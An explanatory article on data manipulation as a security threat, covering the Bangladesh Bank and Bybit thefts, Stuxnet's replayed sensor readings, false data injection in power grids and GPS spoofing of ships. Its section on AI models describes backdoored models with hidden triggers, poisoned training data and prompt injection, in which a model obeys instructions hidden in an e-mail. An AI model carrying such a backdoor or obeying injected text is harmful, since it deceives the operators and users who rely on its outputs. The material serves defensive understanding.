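# Data manipulation as a security threat: altered data, tampered AI models and outputs that cannot be trusted

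## How altering data differs from stealing it

In computer security, data manipulation means inserting, deleting or changing data to influence a result or hide an activity. In data theft, the more familiar kind of attack, an intruder copies data and leaves. When an attacker manipulates data, people keep using it and act on what the attacker has put there. An engineer may rely on a false gauge reading, a doctor on an altered scan, or a bank clerk on a changed ledger. Attackers can also tamper with an artificial-intelligence model, and its operator (the person or organisation that runs a system and relies on its readings or outputs) may use it for months without knowing.

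Security engineers aim to protect three properties, known by their initials as the CIA triad. Confidentiality means only people with permission can see the data. Integrity means nobody has changed the data, or the system that holds it, without authorisation. Availability means the people who need the data can get it in time. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* lists the same three, and under integrity it also includes protection against improper destruction and authenticity, the assurance that data comes from its apparent source.

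An attack can compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability without affecting the other two. Copying a hospital's records without permission, which specialists call exfiltration, breaches confidentiality but leaves the records unchanged. Flooding the hospital's servers with traffic until they stop responding attacks availability. Changing the blood group in a patient's file compromises integrity. The file is still private and still opens promptly, but the next transfusion may kill the patient.

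### The warning of September 2015

James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, discussed both the theft and the alteration of data in *Worldwide Cyber Threats*, a written statement to the House intelligence committee dated 10 September 2015. He cited the theft of 21.5 million personal records from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, whose systems held background investigations of federal employees. Public discussion had focused on confidentiality and availability, Clapper wrote, but in future "we might also see more cyber operations" that change information instead of deleting it or blocking access to it. Officials, executives and investors would make poor decisions if they could not trust what they were reading.

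Clapper dropped the hedge at the hearing itself, telling the committee "I believe we'll see more", according to the trade paper Defense Daily. Admiral Michael Rogers, who ran both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, named data manipulation among the future threats that worried him, because people would "start to question the validity of what we all are looking at".

The emptywheel blog post *What If the Intelligence Community Is Looking for the Wrong Malicious Use* (2015) complained that reporters treated this as a revelation. The complaint was fair, since the security technologist Bruce Schneier had quoted the same paragraph from the annual threat assessment six months earlier in *Threats to Information Integrity* (2015). The Guardian's *Newest cyber threat will be data manipulation, US intelligence chief says* (2015) reported officials' view that such operations had yet to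 appear. That view is hard to reconcile with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings. The article mentions Stuxnet, but as a case of data destruction.

Clapper was also inconsistent about deletion. The written statement counts data-deletion attacks as attacks on availability, but later in the hearing Clapper spoke of "the manipulation or deletion of data" as compromising integrity. Both can be right, depending on what is deleted. If an intruder wipes a whole database, its owner loses access to the data and notices within minutes. But the owner of a list of payments may go on using it after an intruder removes one line, even though the list is now false.

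Clapper's statement said that an attacker who wants to falsify data must also get past an institution's checks against falsification, such as market monitoring and clearing in finance. Five months later, an attacker got past such checks at a central bank.

### Stored, in transit, on screen

In February 2016 thieves broke into Bangladesh Bank's payment system and sent forged instructions over SWIFT, the network banks use to order transfers from one another. They tried to take $951 million, and $81 million was still missing when the defence company BAE Systems published *Two bytes to $951m* (2016). Its analysts had found malicious software that a user in Bangladesh had uploaded to a public malware collection, and they believed it was part of the theft. Fortune (2016) reported from their findings that the software could delete the bank's records of the outgoing requests, intercept the messages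 confirming them and adjust the balances in the logs. The bank also printed its transfer requests as an independent check, so the software tampered with the printer's output as well.

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. Its entry *Data Manipulation* (2020) sorts the technique by where the data is when the attacker changes it. The bank robbers whom the catalogue calls APT38 have changed data in each of these places.

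- **Stored data.** The attacker changes data at rest, in a file or database. APT38, according to MITRE ATT&CK, created, deleted and altered records in the databases behind SWIFT transactions.
- **Transmitted data.** The attacker changes data on its way from one place to another. MITRE ATT&CK gives the case of SWIFT messages that APT38 altered en route to a printer.
- **Runtime data.** The stored data may be perfectly correct, and the attacker changes what the user sees on opening it. APT38 removed the traces of fraudulent transfers from PDF documents at the moment of display, MITRE ATT&CK records.

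In practice, the scheme means that each place needs its own check, because an auditor who inspects only the database will miss a falsified display, and one who reads only the screen will miss whatever the attackers hid there. The thieves in this example evidently covered all of these places, since a clerk who compared the database, the printout and the PDF would have found that they agreed.

### Theft and alteration compared

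An attacker needs only read permission to copy data, but altering it requires write permission somewhere along the data's path, which a well-run organisation grants to fewer people. Making the altered data pass for genuine is harder still. According to MITRE ATT&CK, an adversary targeting a complex system would probably need special expertise and perhaps specialised software, usually after a long campaign of gathering information. A theft of documents may therefore be the first stage of a manipulation, and an operator who closes the case after discovering the theft may be doing so too early.

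A victim of data theft still has all of the original data. The personnel agency's files, for example, were as complete and accurate after the intrusion as before it. Altering data replaces the original, and the victim may have no unaltered copy left.

Altered data also does its harm later, when a person or a machine relies on the false value. Discovering the change before then prevents the damage altogether. This leaves seconds in an automatic control system and possibly years in an archive. A stolen secret is out as soon as somebody copies it, even if the thief does nothing with it for years, so discovering the theft afterwards cannot make it secret again.

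Theft and alteration also leave different evidence. Copying leaves no mark on the data, so signs of theft have to be found elsewhere, such as in access logs, unusually heavy outgoing traffic or the files turning up for sale. Altered data contains evidence of the attack, but finding it requires something to compare the data with, such as an earlier copy, a second instrument or a counterparty's books. MITRE therefore suggests watching for programs other than the database software that write to database files, and comparing a file's hash when it is sent with its hash when it arrives. An operator who does neither will probably learn of the change from its consequences, and may blame them on bad luck or worn machinery.

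Alteration is, in principle, easier to undo than theft, because a victim cannot take back what a thief has learned. A company can replace stolen passwords, but a federal employee cannot replace the personal history in a background investigation. An operator can restore altered data from a known-good copy, meaning an earlier version trusted to be untampered. MITRE ATT&CK recommends keeping backups off the system and out of the attacker's reach. A backup made after the alteration will contain it, however, so the operator needs to know at least roughly when the alteration happened. Restoring a ledger also does not reverse the payments people made while it was wrong.

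### Unchanged, authentic and true

Clapper defined integrity as "accuracy and reliability". Engineers who design file checks use the word much more narrowly, and official definitions vary too. *Integrity*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, collects more than twenty definitions from government documents. Most require only that nobody has altered the data without authorisation since its creation. Those that follow the statute add authenticity. One includes preserving the data's original "quality and accuracy", and another, from satellite navigation, refers to the trust one can place in the data's correctness. Integrity can therefore refer to three separate properties, which are that data is unchanged, that it comes from the stated source, and that it is true.

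Two tools from cryptography help people check whether a file has been altered and who vouched for it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one digit of the file changes the fingerprint, so anyone who noted the original hash in a safe place can later tell whether the file is still the same. A digital signature is a code that the signer produces for one particular file using a secret key. Everyone else can check the code with a matching public key but cannot produce it, so a valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key vouched for the file and that the file has not changed since.

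A thermometer in a vaccine refrigerator might sign every reading it sends but be badly calibrated, so that it reads four degrees too low. The refrigerator should stay between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius. If it warms to 10 degrees, the thermometer reports 6, and the pharmacist's computer finds the signature valid. The reading comes from the right thermometer and nobody has changed it, but the vaccines are spoiling. An attacker could get the same result without touching any software by taping a cold pack to the probe. If an intruder instead overwrote the 6 with a 10, the signature check would fail even though the number would be correct.

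Schneier's June 2025 essay *The Age of Integrity* describes a narrow and a broad sense of "integrity". In the narrow sense, it means that nobody tampers with data in storage or in transit; one of Schneier's examples of a violation is murdering someone by deleting an allergy from their medical record. In the broad sense, it means that data is correct from collection to deletion, so even an honest mistake is a breach. Clive Robinson, a reader, objected in a comment on the essay that this stretches the word too far, because garbage that arrives unchanged has integrity but is still garbage. Robinson has the stronger argument about the term, since a computer can test whether a file is unchanged, but someone has to check the file against what it describes to find out whether it is true. Schneier is right, though, that a person harmed by a false reading cares whether it is true, and a guarantee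 that nobody altered it in storage or transit is of little use to them.

### A genuine signature on the wrong transaction

The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, somewhat blurs these distinctions. On 21 February 2025 the exchange lost ether worth $1.46 billion, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft until Binance lost $6.3 billion in October 2026. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026) reports that the FBI blames the same North Korean hackers for both thefts. The hackers are known by several names, including APT38.

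Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, an account whose keys stay offline. A small program on the Ethereum blockchain controlled the account and carried out a transaction only if at least three authorised people had signed it. Bybit's staff prepared and signed transactions using Safe{Wallet}, a web application from another company. On the day of the theft, they meant to make a routine transfer to a wallet connected to the internet.

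*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the attack from code the attackers left behind. The attackers took over a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and used it to change the code that the website sent to visitors' browsers. The site behaved as usual for other customers. When a Bybit signer went to approve a transfer from the cold wallet, the altered page showed the expected transfer but sent a different transaction to the signer's device. After receiving the signature, the page restored the original details so that the next signer would see nothing odd. The signed transaction replaced the program governing the wallet with one the attackers controlled. It moved no ether itself, but it allowed the attackers to empty the wallet afterwards.

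Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last to sign. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* relays his account that the web address was genuine and that every signer saw the correct destination and data on the page.

The signers had one more check, because the hardware device that holds a signer's key can display what it is about to sign. An investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM says they approved without verifying the full details there. Rivas and colleagues say much the same, but their reconstruction makes it hard to blame the signers. The genuine and false requests differ in strings of characters that no human can read, plus one setting for the type of operation. That setting was unusual, but Bybit had used it legitimately in January. Even the better devices, which show such requests field by field, could not decode an instruction nested inside another.

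Bybit's automated fraud detection also missed the transaction. A Check Point security researcher quoted in the same article said that such systems look for anomalies in transaction patterns, and that a transaction obtained by deceiving the right people can look normal.

The malicious code had been public for two days before the theft. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* reports that the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, saved a copy of the site containing the code on 19 February, and that a copy saved after the theft does not contain it. The code disappeared two minutes after the attack, according to *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025); investigators also recovered it from a browser's stored files. Anyone who had compared the delivered page with the version its makers wrote could have caught the attack in time. Rivas and colleagues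 note that a browser that accepted only code with an expected hash would have refused the altered file, unless the attackers could also rewrite the surrounding page.

The Bybit attackers altered data in order to steal. Their deception had to last only until the third signature, and the loss was then obvious, unlike in quiet sabotage. The case also differs from the Bangladesh theft, where falsified records delayed the discovery of transfers that had already gone out, because the attackers at Bybit used the falsified display to obtain the approval itself.

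Safe{Wallet}'s team rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials, according to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), which supports the software's community, so the website's integrity could be restored. But blockchain analysts and police had recovered or frozen only about $40 million, less than 3 per cent of the stolen money. Bybit stressed that two outside firms had found no sign of compromise in its own infrastructure. That appears to be correct, but it was little help, because Bybit's staff relied on a page that someone else ran.

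The signatures were valid. The wallet's program checked that they matched the transaction it had received, then executed it. A valid signature shows that a key was used to sign specific data, but not what the key's owner believed they were signing.

### Stolen and tampered AI models

A modern AI model learns its behaviour from examples, unlike ordinary software, whose instructions are written by one programmer and can be read by another. A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with arbitrary values. During pre-training, the model predicts each next piece of a word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and a computer adjusts the weights after every batch to make the right answer slightly more likely. Fine-tuning then continues the process on a much smaller and more selective set of examples, such as helpful answers to questions. All the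 material the model learns from at either stage is its training data. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. The finished weights are a file, which an intruder can steal by copying it or alter by overwriting it.

An attacker can tamper with a model without degrading its general performance. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to a trigger, which is a word, pattern or context chosen by the attacker. A coding model with a backdoor could write sound programs for nearly everyone but insecure ones when the trigger is present. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so they would show nothing wrong.

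The comparison between theft and alteration carries over to weights without much change.

| | Stolen weights | Tampered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Read access to the file | Write access to the file, to the training data or to the servers that load the model |
| What the developer still holds | The same model as before | A different model from the one intended |
| When the harm occurs | When the thief runs the copy or adapts it | When someone relies on an output, perhaps only after a trigger |
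| What might reveal it | Large outgoing transfers, or the model appearing elsewhere | A hash that no longer matches, a jump in the recorded error rate, strange behaviour in use |
| What repairs it | Nothing, as far as the copy is concerned | An earlier checkpoint, or new training if the fault came in with the data |

Dave Banerjee, who works on AI integrity at the think tank IAPS, argues that the field has focused on theft and neglected tampering, since the research organisation RAND has published a detailed report on keeping model weights secret but no equivalent framework exists for keeping them untampered. Banerjee thinks that crude changes to finished weights are a minor worry. Setting weights to zero is obvious on inspection, and adding random noise makes the model's errors jump compared with the values that developers log at each checkpoint. However, he suspects that companies in a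 hurry may not check those logs. An intruder could also leave the real weights alone and swap in another model on the servers that answer users, but regularly comparing the model on those servers with a reference hash should catch that.

Training data is the harder problem. Poisoned data is data that an attacker planted or altered to shape a model's behaviour, and a model trained on it still matches its reference hash because the file is exactly what the training run produced. Attackers may not need write access to anything the developer owns, since they can publish text on the open web and hope that a developer collects it. They can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the desired effect, and later fine-tuning may remove the effect, so Banerjee calls the method "spray and pray". Tampering with the fine-tuning data generally requires insider access but gives the attacker a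 better chance of success.

Repair can also extend well beyond the model. In Banerjee's invented 2028 scenario, a coding model with a backdoor writes subtly insecure software for American customers, and its developer finds out after nine months. Retraining the model would be easier than checking every program updated in those months, all of which are now suspect. Banerjee concedes in a footnote that such a broad trigger would make early discovery more likely. This is a serious weakness in the scenario, but even a narrow backdoor leaves the model's owner with outputs to trace.

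Schneier's essay goes further than Banerjee's. "If you're building an AI system, integrity is your biggest security problem", Schneier writes, on the ground that most attacks on AI are integrity attacks. The essay names five points at which someone can interfere:

- the training data, for instance by planting misleading documents in it;
- the model itself, by changing or replacing the weights;
- the input, as when small stickers on a road sign cause a driving system to misread it;
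- the output, if someone changes an answer between the model and the person or program that uses it;
- the feedback, meaning whatever flows from use back into the model, such as users' ratings of its answers.

Schneier's essay is a useful overview, but its ranking is an assertion, because he does not count incidents or compare losses. A company whose model weights have just gone to a rival might rank its problems differently. The argument also depends heavily on a broad definition of integrity. The essay's main example of an input problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an e-mail, and the model follows them. The e-mail arrives exactly as its sender wrote it, from the address it names, so checking a hash or signature would not help. The failure occurs when the model treats a stranger's text as an order from its operator.

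## False sensor readings at Natanz and in power grids

Operators of large plants rarely see the machinery they run. Sensors measure pressure, speed or voltage and send the values to a controller, a small industrial computer that opens valves and sets motor speeds. The controller passes the values to screens in a control room. An attacker who falsifies these values can therefore make both the controller and the operators act on wrong information.

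Stuxnet, the malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known example. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed to separate the lighter uranium that reactors and bombs need, and their rotors break easily. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) is the fullest account of how the software worked. Langner, a German consultant on control-system security, found two attacks on the rotors in the code. The earlier one raised the gas pressure and the later one changed the rotors' speed. Only the pressure attack replayed recorded sensor readings, though popular accounts often say the speed attack did.

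### A plant that expected breakdowns

The IR-1 centrifuge used at Natanz is based on a European design from around 1970. Iran never got it to run reliably, but could build new ones faster than the old ones broke. Iranian engineers grouped the machines into cascades of 164, divided into 15 stages, and gave each cascade a protection system that kept enrichment going when individual machines failed. When a sensor detected dangerous vibration in a centrifuge, three fast valves cut it off from the pipes, and engineers could replace it while the others kept running.

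Cutting off several centrifuges in one stage, however, raised the pressure in the others, which put more stress on their rotors. Iran therefore added an exhaust valve to every stage, which opened when the pressure passed a set limit. The control-room screens showed running centrifuges as green dots and isolated ones as grey dots. Grey dots were common enough to appear in official press photographs from 2008, and a few more would hardly have made anyone suspect sabotage.

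### The overpressure attack

The earlier version of Stuxnet infected the controllers of the protection system, each of which managed up to six cascades. Such a controller normally copies the sensor values into its memory, runs its control program on them and sends the program's commands to the valves. Stuxnet replaced the automatic copying with its own, so every incoming and outgoing value passed through the attackers' code. At first the code left the values unchanged, and the plant ran as usual. According to *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues from the security company Symantec, the code could wait about a month for the right moment. Among other things, it checked that the valves had stopped changing position and that most pressures were in the expected range.

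The code then recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds, one snapshot per second, and replayed the recording in a loop throughout the attack. The control program kept running on these old values, but its commands no longer had any effect. The screens and software alarms received the same recording, which showed normal pressure. According to Symantec, the code also blocked any changes that operators tried to make to the valves during the attack.

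Showing old, genuine readings in place of current ones is called a replay attack. Every value in the recording came from the right sensor and was accurate when measured, so a check for impossible or unusual values would have found nothing.

Meanwhile, the code closed 330 valves on 110 of a cascade's centrifuges and left the other 54 centrifuges open, according to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a think tank that follows nuclear programmes. The code shut the stages at both ends, where the enriched and depleted gas leave the cascade. The stage where gas enters stayed fully open, so gas kept flowing in but could not get out.

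The exhaust valves should have released the pressure. Small separate controllers operated the valves and had their own connections to the pressure sensors, so the replayed recording did not reach these controllers. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the attackers changed the sensors' calibration instead. A pressure controller uses the calibration to convert electrical signals into pressure readings, and after the change it would have read any signal as normal. The sensors on the incoming and outgoing pipes needed the same change, because they would otherwise have shut off the feed and raised an alarm.

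Symantec's analysts and Langner disagree about what some of the valves do. McDonald and colleagues at Symantec describe a group of "auxiliary valves" that control the flow into and out of the stages, and in their reconstruction the code opens nearly all of them towards the end. The Langner Group, Langner's company, identifies the first fifteen as the overpressure relief valves. If that is right, opening them would have vented the gas and ended the danger.

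The two analyses also differ on what the attackers wanted. McDonald and colleagues point out that the code waited up to two hours for the pressure to rise to as much as five times its normal value. At that pressure, the gas could turn solid and seriously damage the plant. Langner thinks the attackers took care to avoid such damage, because the wreckage of hundreds of centrifuges would have led Iranian engineers to the cause. He thinks the attack was meant to strain the rotors so that they broke early, perhaps weeks afterwards. Neither analysis could establish whether the attack worked.

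### The rotor-speed attack

In 2009 the attackers switched to the drive system, which had its own smaller controllers, each setting the speed of the 164 motors in one cascade. The rotors normally turned at 63,000 revolutions per minute. Stuxnet sent commands to run them at 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it sent commands to slow them almost to a standstill and bring them back up to speed over fifty minutes. An IR-1 rotor vibrates violently at certain speeds below its operating speed, and may break each time it passes through one of them.

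Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that the higher speed would move the rotor wall at 443 metres per second, about the most its aluminium can withstand. But they doubted that the rotors had time to reach the commanded speeds. In the slowing phase, the speed might have fallen by less than a fifth before the attack ended.

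While this attack ran, it suspended the control program instead of playing back a recording. The screens took the rotor speed from the controller's memory, which only the control program updated, so they would have kept showing the last value from before the attack. A frozen speed reading would look normal because rotor speed is constant in normal operation, whereas a frozen pressure reading might have attracted attention because pressure fluctuates.

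Langner calls the later attack rude by comparison. An engineer using ordinary diagnostic software would eventually have noticed a control program that stopped for up to an hour, and staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the rotors change speed if they had taken off their ear protection. But the attackers had prepared for one obvious check. An engineer who suspected the controller would read its program back to an engineering computer, and Symantec's 2011 dossier explains that Stuxnet hid its additions from anyone who did this.

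### Damage and discovery

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Albright and colleagues worked this out from the reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors found 11 of the 18 cascades in one part of the plant disconnected. The timing fits the speed attack, and the normal motor frequency in Stuxnet's code, 1,064 hertz, matches that of the IR-1 centrifuge. President Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

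The evidence that Stuxnet caused the centrifuge losses is circumstantial. Up to a tenth of the plant's centrifuges failed in an ordinary year, so the plant lost roughly a year's worth in a few months. A badly made batch could also explain this, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same period. Albright and colleagues concluded that Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but that questions remained. Three years later, Langner still described the outcome as unclear because nobody outside Iran knew how many controllers the software had infected. He nevertheless estimated that Stuxnet set the Iranian programme back by two years, which seems more precise than his evidence allows.

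Langner argues that the attackers wanted to make the plant's behaviour incomprehensible to the people in charge of it. Engineers who trusted their readings would have looked for the fault in rotors, bearings and suppliers. The broken machines may not have been the main harm, since Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010, more than it was running.

No reading at Natanz is known to have exposed the sabotage. Somebody uploaded the earlier version of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but it looked like an ordinary engineering project and analysts did not recognise it until about six years later. The 2009 version was discovered because it spread on its own between Windows computers, using previously unknown flaws in the operating system. Its later variants carried drivers signed with a key belonging to the chipmaker Realtek, so Windows accepted them as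 genuine. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, reported it on 17 June 2010. By late September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran, and its researchers and Langner had found the code meant for the controllers.

Iran could have found Stuxnet earlier. In Langner's laboratory, infected monitoring software requested data from the controllers every five seconds that no legitimate program uses, and he thinks a thorough check of this traffic would have revealed a problem within hours. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told him that the team did no testing of its own in 2010 and followed the foreign researchers' findings instead.

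### Exposing a replay with a random signal

A replay attack works best on a plant in a steady state, where readings from an hour ago look much like current ones. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) points out that an attacker can replay readings without detailed knowledge of the plant. Causing damage while the replayed readings hide it, as at Natanz, may require a great deal of that knowledge.

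Control engineers have proposed a way to detect old sensor recordings replayed as live readings. The operator adds small random changes to the commands sent to a valve or motor, then checks whether the sensors respond as the plant's physics predicts. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) calls the random signal a physical watermark. A recording contains the plant's response to earlier changes, so it will not match the response expected from the new ones.

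In a simple case, suppose that changing the command by d moves a pressure reading by b × d a moment later, and that the reading also contains ordinary noise with variance σ². (Variance measures how widely values scatter.) The operator draws the changes at random with variance U and subtracts the expected response from each reading. If the reading is live, only the noise remains. A replayed reading contains the response to some earlier change d′, so the remainder is b × (d′ − d) plus noise, and its variance is σ² + 2b²U. With b = 1, σ² = 1 and U = 0.5, the variance doubles from 1 to 2. A single reading isn't enough to detect the replay, but the difference would be hard to miss over a few hundred readings.

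A larger U exposes the replay sooner but disturbs the plant more. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) therefore evaluates such schemes by both their detection rate and how much they degrade the plant's performance. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) treats the choice of signal as an optimisation problem and, for operators who lack an exact model, gives a method that learns the plant's behaviour while the plant runs. Adding the signal only periodically also reduces the disturbance, but presumably gives an attacker intervals without the signal to exploit.

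The test fails if the attacker can see the random signal and knows how the plant responds to it, because the attacker can then calculate the right response and add it to the false readings. At Natanz, the attackers' code sat between the control program and the valves, where it could have read every such signal, and the attackers evidently knew the plant very well. The operators would have needed to run the test on equipment outside the infected controller and accept deliberate disturbances in a plant full of fragile machines. Checking for repeated readings would have been simpler and might have helped them more. Real sensors are noisy, so pressure readings that repeat exactly every 21 seconds are unlikely to be live, although an attacker who expects this check can add some noise to the recording.

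### How false readings pass a power grid's checks

At Natanz, all the readings that mattered reached the screens through infected controllers. A power grid's control centre receives readings from hundreds of meters in different places, more than it needs, and uses the surplus to find faulty ones. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get past this check by coordinating changes to several readings. They first presented the idea at a conference in 2009.

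The control centre wants to know the state of the grid, chiefly the voltage angle at each junction, or bus. Alternating current rises and falls in waves, and the angle tells how far the wave at one bus runs ahead of the wave at another. Power flows from the bus that is ahead to the one that is behind. Meters measure these flows and the power entering or leaving at each bus, and a computer works back from the readings to the angles. Engineers call this state estimation. They often use a simplified linear model:

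z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of n unknown angles, z is the list of m meter readings, and e is the list of small random meter errors. H is a table with one row for each meter and one column for each angle, and each entry gives the effect of that angle on that meter's reading. The grid's layout and the electrical properties of the lines determine these entries.

With more readings than unknowns, usually no single x fits every reading exactly. The computer therefore chooses the estimate x̂ that fits best in the least-squares sense. It makes the sum of the squared gaps between the actual readings z and the implied readings Hx̂ as small as possible, and gives accurate meters more weight. The solution is

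x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W contains the weights and Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns exchanged. The computer then calculates the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps that remain. A faulty meter usually contradicts the others and makes the residual large. If it exceeds a threshold τ, which engineers set high enough that random errors rarely reach it, the computer reports bad data.

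Suppose two equally accurate meters measure one unknown, x, with H = (1, 2), so the first should show x and the second 2x. If the true value is x = 5 and the meters have no error, they read z = (5, 10). The least-squares estimate is then x̂ = (z₁ + 2z₂)/5 = 25/5 = 5, and the residual is 0.

An attacker now raises the second reading to 12. The estimate becomes (5 + 24)/5 = 5.8, which implies readings of 5.8 and 11.6. The readings the computer received, 5 and 12, differ from these by −0.8 and 0.4, so the residual is √0.8, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the computer would raise an alarm.

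If the attacker changes both readings, to (6, 12), the estimate is (6 + 24)/5 = 6. A grid whose true state was 6 would produce exactly these readings, so the residual is 0, even though the estimate is now further from the truth than before.

This works for a grid of any size. Let the attacker add a list of changes a to the readings, choosing a = Hc, where c is any list of errors the attacker would like to see in the estimate. The new estimate is

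x̂′ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH cancels to leave c unchanged. The new residual is

‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

which is the old one. If the genuine readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, whatever the size of c. In the example, c = 1 and a = (1, 2). The check tests whether the readings are consistent with some possible state of the grid, and the attacker has replaced one possible state with another.

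### What the attacker must know and control

To calculate a, the attacker has to know H, at least for the part of the grid under attack. H changes whenever a line goes out of service for maintenance or after a fault, and normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker must also be able to change the readings, either on their way to the estimation program or at the meters, many of which are in guarded substations.

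An attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an undetectable change, but fewer often suffice. Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on standard test grids with between 9 and 300 buses. In every grid, four well-chosen meters were enough to make the estimate wrong somewhere, even though the largest grid had 1,122. Few meters are enough because most buses connect to only a few others, so a change in one bus's angle affects only a few readings. An attacker who can't choose which meters to compromise needs far more. In the largest grid, controlling a random 30 per cent of the meters made the attack possible in about 60 per cent of trials.

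Causing a particular error is also harder than causing any error. In the 300-bus grid, an attacker needed to tamper with at most 27 meters to put a chosen false value into one chosen variable, and with between 60 and 140 to do so for ten variables at once.

These results come from a computer model that simplifies the physics. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in a large real grid the relation between angles and power is not quite linear, so changes calculated from H would fit less well and might have limited effect. They add that experienced operators might notice a problem that the software misses. A false estimate does harm only if somebody acts on it, for example by redirecting power away from a line that is not overloaded. Their work still disproves the assumption behind the check, that bad readings will be inconsistent with the good ones.

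### Protected meters and independent clocks

A defender can rule out these undetectable attacks by protecting enough meters. In the small example, if the attacker cannot alter the first meter's reading, the change in that reading must be 0. Since a = Hc makes that change equal to c, c must also be 0, and no undetectable attack is possible. In a larger grid, the protected meters must be enough to determine every unknown by themselves. That takes at least as many meters as there are unknowns, or about 300 of the 1,122 in the largest test grid. Protecting fewer makes the attack harder but leaves some part of the grid open to it.

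Even with full protection, an attacker can alter readings slightly without being detected, because the computer has to tolerate ordinary meter errors. With the first meter safe and a threshold of 0.5, an attacker could still raise the second reading from 10 to about 11.1 without an alarm and move the estimate from 5 to about 5.4. Liu and colleagues call this a generalised false data injection attack, and found that the errors it can cause grow with the size of the grid.

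Utilities can also install phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly and give the estimation program new readings to compare with the old ones. The units help against an attacker who cannot alter their readings too. But comparing angles at places hundreds of kilometres apart requires closely synchronized clocks, and the units usually take their time from GPS satellites. At 60 hertz, a clock error of a thousandth of a second shifts the measured angle by 21.6 degrees. Sensors that look independent may therefore share a time source that an attacker can falsify for all of them at once.

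### False positions at sea

GPS signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and civilian ones are usually neither encrypted nor signed. A transmitter that broadcasts a stronger imitation, which is known as spoofing, can make a receiver calculate the wrong position or time. A spoofed receiver appears to work normally, whereas a crew will soon notice jamming because it drowns out the signal and leaves the receiver without a position.

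Ships' transponder broadcasts provide a public record of GPS spoofing. International rules require all passenger vessels and other ships above 300 gross tons to carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity, course and GPS position. When someone spoofs a ship's GPS receiver, the transponder broadcasts the false position. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) analysed transponder broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

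The researchers looked for reported movements that no ship can make. A program predicted each ship's next position from its recent speed and course, and flagged reports that were more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or placed the ship on land. It counted an episode only when at least 70 per cent of the reports in a half-hour window were implausible. The researchers then kept only areas where several ships showed such anomalies together, because a single ship in an impossible place may have a broken transponder or a captain who wants to hide the ship's location.

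The program found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, with a median length of 40 minutes. They clustered in 31 areas, and at least 22 of these, including parts of the Black Sea and the Red Sea, showed strong evidence of spoofing. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing, the program typically flagged fewer than one ship in a thousand, so heavy traffic alone does not explain the clusters. Independent reports of interference matched 13 of the 31 areas.

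The evidence for some of the others is weak. In the Gulf of Mexico, only 13 ships met the strict criteria in the worst month, while counting every implausible report raised the number to 1,196. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a smaller project using the same kind of data, found recurring patterns in the Baltic, but its program also flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be data errors. Ship broadcasts cannot show who transmitted the false signal or from where.

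One of the areas was in the Red Sea near Sudan. In January 2025, ships there appeared to jump onto perfectly straight tracks, tens of kilometres long, before returning to their real positions. In May, the container ship MSC Antonia showed the same false track and ran aground there. It was stuck for more than five weeks, at a cost of millions of dollars. Raymaker and colleagues attribute the grounding to spoofing and say their method could have identified the danger area months earlier.

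The method compares readings with a model of what is physically possible, much as a grid's control centre does, and it has the same weakness. It would not detect a spoofer who moved a ship's apparent position slowly, or by less than 5 kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues therefore call their figures a lower bound. A small, gradual error may also be more dangerous to a ship in a narrow channel than a jump onto dry land, because the crew would recognise the jump as false and stop trusting the screen.

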